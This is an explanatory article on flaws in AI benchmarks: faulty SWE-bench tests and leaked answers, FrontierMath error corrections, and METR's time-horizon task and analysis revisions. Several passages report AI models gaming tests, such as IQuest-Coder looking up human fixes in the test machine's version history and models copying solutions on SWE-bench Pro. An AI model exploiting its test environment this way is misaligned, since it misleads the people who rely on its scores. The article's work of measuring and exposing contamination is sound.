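The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. Each problem starts with an issue, which is a report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and a copy of the code from before a human programmer fixed it. After the model changes the code, testers run two groups of tests that it has not seen. The first group fails on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second group passes on the original code and should still pass, to check that the model has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

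Some of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair because the issue was too vague or the tests too specific. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that 5–10% of those 500 were still invalid. They also found that about 90% of the problems would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and that nearly half came from a single project, Django.

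Scores rose quickly at first. Depending on the harness, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, solved 23% or 33% of the problems, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved 62% or 70%. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only 6 points in six months.

Some of these scores came from incomplete tests. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 problems, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A score of 75% on 477 problems could be from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500, depending on the model's results on the other 23. The real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its computers, and found that excluding them would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only a tenth of a point.

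### OpenAI's audit of the failures

When progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to faulty problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%).

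The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one problem from the Pylint project, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A model that fixes the bug but gives the function a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't mention. For example, one human fix in the mathematics package SymPy dealt with three issues, but the model was shown only one and tested on all three.

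The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because o3 often failed them, and a good model is likely to often fail problems whose tests reject correct solutions. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. Those probably include few overly strict tests, since o3 passed them consistently, but they could include tests that are too lenient.

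METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found signs that the tests are too lenient. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, that had passed the tests, and they would have rejected many of them. Because maintainers may also reject code that works, their verdicts don't give an error rate for the tests.

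A model that failed all 82 faulty problems could score at most 83.6%, close to the 80.9% reached in early 2026. An Anthropic model later scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than 50 of them. A model can pass a faulty problem if its solution happens to match what the hidden tests require, or if it memorized the solution during training.

OpenAI had already seen evidence of memorization. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI staff had considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required an "edit_only" parameter that was not specified in the issue. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the correct detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

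### Answers in the training data and on the test computer

To check for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem on the test. GPT-5 had access to the human fix and could change its approach over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact fix for one issue from a snippet of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced an issue and its fix, including the line numbers, from little more than the problem's ID.

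This shows that all three models had seen some of the test material in training. It doesn't show how many points they gained from it, because OpenAI published selected examples and didn't say how many of the 500 problems each model remembered. OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark" is plausible, but its published evidence doesn't establish it. Epoch still ran the test in September 2026 but labelled it "Flawed".

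A model can also find the answers during the test. In early 2026, IQuest-Coder, a model with 40 billion parameters, seemed to beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the test computer held each project's complete version history, including changes made after the issue, and the model looked up the human solutions. When its developer repeated the test in the official environment, the score fell from 81.4% to 76.2%, according to aicybr's technical review *IQuest-Coder-V1*. Epoch prevents this by deleting the later history and blocking network access.

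### How the two errors affect a trend

Leaked answers raise scores, and tests that reject correct solutions lower them. Suppose a model can solve half of the problems on a test without help, but has memorised the answers to 20% of all the problems. It gets the memorised problems right and half of the rest, so it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, instead of 50%.

If the test also includes faulty problems that no model can pass, the score is

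score = (1 − f) × [a + l(1 − a)]

where a is the model's true accuracy, l is the share of answers that leaked and f is the share of faulty problems. The formula assumes that leaks and faults are spread evenly over easy and hard problems. With a true accuracy of 50% and a fault rate of 16%, about the minimum for SWE-bench Verified, the scores are:

| | No leaks | 20% leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No faulty problems | 50% | 60% |
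| 16% faulty problems | 42% | 50.4% |

In the bottom right cell, the two errors almost cancel, so the score is nearly correct. It would become wrong if either error changed.

A fixed set of faulty problems makes real progress look smaller and puts a ceiling on scores, which readers may mistake for a limit of the technology. It can't create a rising trend by itself, because every model faces the same problems, but growing leakage can. If three successive models all have a true accuracy of 50% but have memorised none, 10% and 20% of the answers, they will score 50%, 55% and 60% on a test without faults. Constant leakage makes progress look smaller. With 20% of the answers leaked throughout, a true improvement from 50% to 70% appears as a rise from 60% to 76%.

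Leakage usually grows as copies and discussions of a public test accumulate online and end up in the training data of later models. SWE-bench probably had some leakage from the start. Brand and Denain point out that half of its issues date from 2020 or earlier, so even the first models tested could have been trained on the fixes.

### SWE-bench Pro, recommended and then disowned

In February, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, made by Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks, which are harder and cover several programming languages. OpenAI had found fewer and milder leaks in it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, also moved its public dashboard to the new test, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

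The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too and published the results in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review by human engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI summarised this as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

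These percentages are shares of the whole test, unlike the 59.4% for Verified. They could still be too low, because only the 286 suspicious tasks were reviewed closely. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of every task, which found 15–24% of them unsolvable.

Tasks counted as "broken" have faults that can raise or lower scores. Some tests were so incomplete that a partial fix could pass, which raises scores. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%. Excluding these, about 23–25% of tasks had other faults, such as overly strict tests or misleading instructions, which can lower scores. If all of those tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 77%, but the best one scored 80.3%. It must therefore have passed some tasks that reviewers considered unfair, whether by guessing well or by knowing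 the answer.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because models were copying solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The faulty tasks can't explain a 57-point rise. Copying could explain part of it, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

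### Detecting contamination

Researchers can detect leaks by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If a model does much better on the old ones, it has probably seen them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends replacing fixed questions with many controlled variants, such as the same problem with different numbers. But it warns that variants would miss another kind of contamination. A model trained on 10,000 similar exercises may solve the next one by following a familiar pattern, even if it has never seen that exact question.

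The comparison also requires the two sets of questions to be equally hard, which is uncertain for FrontierMath, a mathematics test by Epoch. OpenAI paid for the test and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in its hardest tier, while Epoch withheld the other 20. If this access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of those problems and 50% of the withheld ones. This is reassuring, but the withheld problems may have been easier, which would hide a small advantage. Testers could check by running other companies' models on both sets. If those models also scored higher on the withheld problems, by the same amount, OpenAI's access made no difference.

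A second approach uses questions written after the model's training ended. *SWE-rebench* (2025) collects new GitHub issues automatically and marks a result as possibly contaminated if it includes issues older than the model's release. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which describes a similar test, reports that leading coding agents did poorly on its newer problems, but that test also covers more projects, so its problems may just be harder. Brand and Denain mention a case in which a model did better on issues from after its training, though the sample was small. Because the questions must keep changing to stay ahead of training data, scores from different years come from different questions, which brings back the risk of a false trend.

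The third approach is to test a model's memory directly, as OpenAI did. In a related 2025 test by Liang and colleagues, cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), models gave the correct file path for SWE-bench problems up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for files from outside the benchmark. Because the second figure shows how often a model can get the path right without having seen the benchmark, only the excess over it suggests a leak.

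A model may also have learned from a leaked answer without being able to recite it. *LogitTrace* (2025) notes that memory tests catch word-for-word recall but underestimate leaks in rephrased questions. Comparing a model's solutions with human-written ones has a similar weakness. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer coding benchmark, found little resemblance between the two but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination. A model could remember the idea behind a fix and write its own code.

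Statistical detectors look for subtler traces, such as whether a model assigns unusually high probability to the exact wording of a test question. They often need probabilities that companies don't release for their commercial models. Even with these probabilities, they can fail. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained models on test questions with worked solutions. The models then assigned almost as high a probability to similar unseen questions as to the ones they had trained on, so detectors could not easily distinguish the two. A developer could therefore contaminate a model heavily at the end of its training and leave little evidence. Contamination during reinforcement learning can also be hard to detect. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) explains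 that most detectors assume the model learned to imitate the text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers.

*SWE Atlas* reports that Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs that Claude Opus 4.7 had memorised answers, and left the suspect problems out of the main scores. This removes some of the score inflation, but if models have memorised different problems, each is scored on a different test. If the memorised problems are also the easier ones, leaving them out makes the model look worse than it is.

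### The corrected FrontierMath

FrontierMath's problems are mostly unpublished, so leaks are less of a concern than on SWE-bench. Its main weakness was wrong answers and faulty questions. Mathematicians wrote the problems to be extremely hard, with the hardest, Tier 4, at research level. This difficulty also made mistakes hard to spot. Early human checks suggested errors in about 5% of problems, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consulting firm Digital Applied.

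In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch checked the flags by hand and released version 2 on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the changes:

| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
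| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Errors had therefore affected 147 of the 350 problems (42%). Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), reported that all scores were higher on version 2 but that models ranked in a similar order. This suggests that most errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong and had affected strong and weak models alike.

Epoch rescored only some older models on FrontierMath v2. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch's announcement, describes them as "a selection of notable models". These models can serve as anchors between the two versions.

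Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists breaks in the old series too. In November 2025, Epoch allowed models ten times as many tokens per problem but re-ran only some recent, high-scoring models. In January 2026, it corrected two Tier 4 problems. One had an error only in its grader, so Epoch could regrade old answers. The other had an error in the question, and Epoch gave the corrected version only to models that had scored above 10%. Weaker models couldn't gain the extra point, worth about 2% of the total, though few of them would probably have solved the problem.

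### From 48% in May to 97.6% in September

In May 2026, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The apparent gain is almost 50 points in four months, but the first score comes from version 1 of the benchmark and the second from version 2.

Google's 48% came from solving 23 of 48 private problems, according to foxxelabs' *Google's AI Co-Mathematician Solves FrontierMath Tier 4 Problems*. Version 2 kept 41 private problems. Digital Applied, using figures from a secondary leaderboard, reports that Google's system scored about 75.6% on the new version, which would be 31 of 41. If that is right, 27.6 points of the apparent gain came with the change of test, and the two systems differ by only 22 points on the same problems.

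The 75.6% is consistent with a rough estimate based on the number of faulty problems. Of the 50 original Tier 4 problems, 19 had errors. Two of the 50 were public, so between 29 and 31 of the 48 private problems were sound. If all 23 problems that Google's system solved were among the sound ones, it had solved 74–79% of them.

The same check raises doubts about Digital Applied's claim that the corrections account for most of GPT-5.5's rise from about 35% on version 1 to 72.5% on version 2. 35% of 48 is 17 problems, or 55–59% of the sound ones. To reach 72.5%, GPT-5.5 would have had to do much better on the corrected problems than on the ones that were already sound. That is possible, but the two runs may also have used different settings, or the second may have scored higher by chance.

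Even the 22-point gap between Google's system and Astra is not a clean measure of progress, because Google's original run had no limit on computation, while other models' runs were limited. Google's system is also an agent built to work on mathematics over long periods rather than a single model. The test has only 41 problems, so each is worth 2.4 points, and the secondary leaderboard lists a margin of error of 6.7 points for Google's 75.6%. Astra scored 97.6%, missing only one problem, so the corrected test can measure almost no further improvement.

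## METR's time horizon: new tasks and new software in mid-series

Unlike a FrontierMath score, METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum, because it measures models in human working time. Once models can do hour-long tasks, METR can add day-long ones and continue the same series. But new tasks can change the results for models it has already measured. In January 2026, METR revised its tasks and switched testing software. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

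### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4). For some tasks METR has no reliable times, so it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

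METR then chooses a harness for each model by trying it on a small set of development tasks. On the main test set, the model attempts every task in six independent runs, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, β (beta) is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from ten hours to twenty.

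A model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.69 would have these chances of success:

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Because the curve is so gradual, small changes in success rate change the horizon a lot. If the model solved 60% of the four-hour tasks instead of 50%, with corresponding gains at other lengths, its horizon would rise from four hours to six.

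To find a trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double according to that line.

The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long a model can work alone. When models complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

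The time horizon makes sense as a single scale only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that how long a task took people strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

### Version 1.1

The original suite had 170 tasks. For version 1.1, METR added 73 and removed 15, bringing the total to 228. It also altered 53 of the tasks it kept, changing the definition of 27, the human time estimate of 13, and both for the remaining 13. That left 102 tasks unchanged, less than half of the new suite. Most of the tasks METR altered or removed had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat.

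The new suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. This made the estimates for the best models more precise. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, compared with six of the original 14, and estimated how long the others take.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old series. Some of the others were no longer available, and the oldest would have needed large changes to the harness. METR also left out models that had been far behind the leaders when they were released, since they would hardly affect the trend. It lists both estimates for seven models:

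| Model | Version 1 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The seven models rank in the same order in both versions, but the gaps between them changed. The November GPT-4 led the March GPT-4 by 57% in the old version and is level with it in the new one. Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrank from 109% to 50%. All the new estimates fall inside the old 95% intervals except the one for the November GPT-4, which is below its old lower bound of 4.0 minutes.

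GPT-4's horizon may be especially hard to measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that nearly all tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are equally hard for AI. In that range, a small change in a model's success rate can correspond to a large change in task length.

### Why only some of the doubling times changed

The effect on the trend depends on the starting year. The last two columns show how much the horizon would grow in a year at each rate.

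| Models released | Doubling time, version 1 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Yearly growth, version 1 | Yearly growth, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6 times | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 times | 17 times |

METR describes the change since 2023 as 20% faster progress. The doubling time is 21% shorter, which means 26% more doublings in the same period.

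The trend since 2023 became steeper because the early estimates fell and the later ones rose. Between the March 2023 GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times in version 1 and 6.5 times in version 1.1. GPT-4's lower estimate accounts for most of the difference. That is only 13% more doublings, so the rest of the steepening comes from the models between these two and from differences in which models METR included.

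The trend since 2019 starts with GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR did not run these models again and used their version 1 estimates in both trends, so the start of the line could not move. The end barely moved, because the 11% rise for Opus 4.5 adds only about 0.15 of a doubling. If GPT-2's horizon was about three seconds, the horizon doubled more than 12 times between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. GPT-4 is closer to the middle of the series, so its lower estimates affect the trend's straightness more than its slope. METR noticed that the points fitted a straight line slightly less well than before.

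The unchanged figure of 196 days is therefore weak evidence that the new tasks made no difference. If the three oldest models had also scored lower on the new suite, the long trend would have become steeper too. GPT-2's horizon might not have changed much, because it depends on the shortest tasks and METR took all 73 additions from a different collection. The effect on GPT-3.5 is harder to guess.

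The margins of error also leave the question open. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside version 1's interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR points out that this interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks. Changing only some of the tasks should have had a smaller effect than replacing them all.

### Separating the tasks from the software

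METR changed its testing software at the same time as its tasks, moving from Vivaria, a system it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK's AI Security Institute. To separate the two effects, it ran three models on both task suites in both systems. The table gives the models' time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
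|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's time horizon by 22 minutes in Vivaria and 41 in Inspect. Switching to Inspect lowered it by 16 minutes on the old tasks but raised it by three on the new ones. GPT-4o's horizon fell by about a third when either the tasks or the software changed alone, and only a little further when both did. The share of the change attributed to the software therefore depends on which change an analyst considers first. Some of the inconsistency is probably noise, since each estimate comes from a limited number of runs.

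METR also ran two more recent models on the old tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 34% longer in Inspect than in Vivaria, and Opus 4.5's was 7% shorter. METR then compared each model's scores task by task, which is a more sensitive test than comparing horizons. The difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and o3, which both did better in Vivaria. METR thinks its Vivaria harness brought out slightly more of their ability. A constant correction for the software would be wrong for at least some models.

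METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes, and that most came from the new tasks and random variation. GPT-4's 35% fall supports this, because the move to Inspect can't explain it. METR ran the new tasks on a March 2023 version of GPT-4 in the old software, before OpenAI withdrew that version.

Even within one system, METR uses different harnesses for different models. The options include Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists separate research on how the choice of harness affects the horizon. Unlike ARC Prize with its Standard harness, METR tries to estimate what each model can do with suitable software. If harnesses improve, METR's trend will include that improvement as well as progress in the models.

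METR accepted that version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity. It had no strict rule for selecting tasks, and it thinks the new ones probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It judged the new suite better overall and "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated". The change is reasonable for measuring what the latest models can do, because the old suite had few tasks that still challenged them and some of its scoring was faulty. It is more of a problem for judging whether progress has sped up, since the revision alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by more than a month. METR published both sets of estimates, so readers can see the effect.

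### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR's report for December 2025 to February 2026 already described the version 1.1 suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To locate a 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model often fails. If a model solves almost every task in the suite, the results would look much the same whether its horizon was slightly longer than the longest tasks or many times longer.

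On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

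The original chart of March 2025 showed a doubling about every seven months, but both articles give the figure as four months, which would make 3.6 months a slight acceleration. At about 110 days, 3.6 months is faster than version 1.1's trend since 2023 (131 days) but slower than its trend since 2024 (89 days), so a doubling time is hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers.

The lengths of the new tasks are estimates of how long a person would need. Timing people on tasks this long is expensive, since three attempts at a 40-hour task take 120 hours of skilled work. Estimates are riskier at the top of the scale because errors there affect mainly the newest models. Suppose horizons appear to double every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year, but the testers have overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two. If that affects only the models at the end of the year,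 one of the doublings comes from the error and the true doubling time is 5.1 months.

In a METR article on the measure's limitations, a main contributor to the original paper, crediting his colleague Tom Cunningham, acknowledges that if METR consistently misjudged the length of the longer tasks in the earlier set, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Errors that are the same at every length matter much less, because they move the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the human times were treated and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, though the horizons changed much more. He could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

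The November update also includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

In the design task, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if a design can pass METR's bar without being useful to its researchers. In that case, models have improved, but the improvement is hard to express as a doubling time because a few verbal grades don't show how far apart the models are.

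Human scoring also makes the series harder to keep consistent because, as at micro1, the reviewers may change or become stricter. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks without clear answers to remain hard to establish.

### Benchmark tasks and work inside AI companies

METR's tasks can also differ from the work people want AI to do. Ramez Naam's essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published on the same day as METR's update, argues that horizons on real work are much shorter and that the gap is growing. From figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI agents in their own research, Naam estimates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

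Naam compares these figures with benchmark horizons, the kind METR measures, and finds the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. That implies benchmark horizons of about nine hours and six hours at 80% success. Naam predicted these horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rather than measuring them directly. The prediction uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. If the prediction is five points too high, the gap is half as large.

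Human time also means something different in each case. METR times people who are new to the task, much like a freelancer or a new employee. Someone who already knows the project can work up to ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites. If company researchers are that fast, this alone would reduce the gaps to about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. A gap would remain, as Naam rightly says, but it would be far smaller than his headline figures.

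His claim that the gap is growing depends partly on the choice of 80% success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for tasks in two ranges of estimated human time. Placing each range at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale and drawing METR's curve through the two points gives rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
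| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon grows by only about 30%. Success improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length. METR warns that in its own measure, whose curve has only two adjustable numbers, better results on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon even if a model does no worse on short ones. The 80% figures here are especially uncertain because they lie far below the two ranges. OpenAI's results for shorter tasks would show whether reliability on them has really improved so slowly.

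On the 50% measure, the gap still grows, but more slowly than Naam suggests. Benchmark horizons, doubling every 3.6 months, would grow about tenfold in a year, while horizons on OpenAI's work, doubling every five months, would grow about fivefold. The levels are also far apart, since 2.2 hours is about an eighteenth of a 40-hour week.

OpenAI's figures are also hard to compare over time, because its staff decide which tasks to give the agents and may choose harder ones as the models improve. The company acknowledges that the mix may have changed, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. With the same agents, the overall success rate would be 52% if tasks were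 split evenly between these two kinds and 68% if four-fifths were monitoring. OpenAI also revised its method between its September and November reports, according to Naam.

METR's suite avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes the list of differences in METR's own paper. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves less room for judgement. The models don't have to cooperate or compete with others, they rarely have to conserve a scarce resource, and few of the tasks penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that it is hard to say what of substance the benchmark measures. That goes too far, because the time a task takes humans predicts whether models succeed at it, and the order of the models held up after a large revision of the suite. His objection is stronger against using the chart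 to predict when AI will replace workers.

METR cautions against that use. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Horizons also differ between fields. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and the models' success, although expensive jobs presumably take longer.

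The way developers create benchmarks may widen the gap further. METR mostly writes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two, which could favour the kinds of work where AI is improving fastest. Companies can also train their models on tasks that a program can score. Models will tend to do better on METR's tasks than on ordinary work unless those tasks are more realistic than the companies' training exercises.

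One way to link the two kinds of evidence would be to give company researchers some of METR's tasks and measure how much faster they finish than METR's contractors. Until someone does this, nobody knows how much of Naam's gap comes from the agents doing worse on real work and how much from a different definition of an hour.

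## METR's time horizon: the same runs under different analyses

In January 2026, METR changed its tasks and software and had to run many models again. On 3 March, it corrected a mistake in the statistical analysis, which lowered the published 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% without any new runs.

METR publishes the outcomes of individual runs, so outsiders can try other analyses. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), one such re-analysis, counts 24,008 runs in the version 1.1 data. When two analysts fit different curves to the same runs, any difference in their horizon estimates comes from the analysis, not the models' behaviour.

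### A penalty that flattened the curves

METR's success curve for each model has two adjustable numbers, the 50% horizon h and the slope β. The usual method is to choose the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable, or in technical terms maximise the log-likelihood. Until March, METR's code maximised something slightly different:

C × log-likelihood − β²

with C set to 10. Subtracting β² made steep curves score worse, so the fitted curves came out too flat. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, explains the mistake in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note that METR published on 20 March. METR fixed it by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

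The penalty acted only on the slope, so it flattened the fitted curve while still matching the model's average success rate across the suite. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its 50% point is already at a longer task length than most of them, and flattening the curve moves it to even longer tasks. For a weak model, which fails most of the tasks, flattening the curve moves the 50% point to even shorter ones.

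As a simplified example, suppose the correct and flattened curves give the same success rate on one-hour tasks, and the penalty makes every slope 5% too shallow. The distance from one hour to the horizon, measured in doublings, then grows by a factor of 1/0.95.

| | Correct horizon | Horizon with penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −13% |
| Strong model | 12 hours | 13.7 hours | +14% |

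The correct horizons differ by 7.5 doublings and the penalised ones by 7.9, so the penalty makes progress look about 5% faster than it was. In METR's data, the penalty changed 50% horizons more for recent models than for early ones, which made the recent part of the trend too steep. It also lowered 80% horizons for nearly all models, because a flatter curve drops below 80% at shorter task lengths.

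METR had to refit the old runs because the error raised some values and lowered others, so no single factor could correct the whole series. Correcting only new models would have created a false slowdown. *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal blog, recorded METR's original horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 14.5 hours. The corrected value is 11 hours 59 minutes. If METR had kept the old figure, an equally capable successor would have appeared to have a 17% shorter horizon.

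Figures already quoted from the official series don't change when METR recomputes it. The same blog had used the 14.5-hour figure in a forecast that models would reach a horizon of 60 hours in July 2026. METR (2026) calculated the version 1.1 figures, including the doubling time of 89 days since 2024, in January with the penalty still in place, and people continued to quote them after the fix. Months after version 1.1 replaced the original suite, an explanatory answer on METR's own tracking page still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, roughly the version 1 value.

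### How more successes can shorten a horizon

The penalty was a mistake, but METR also has to make choices that have no single right answer. Barry tested many of these choices on Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time.

In one test, he changed the model's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

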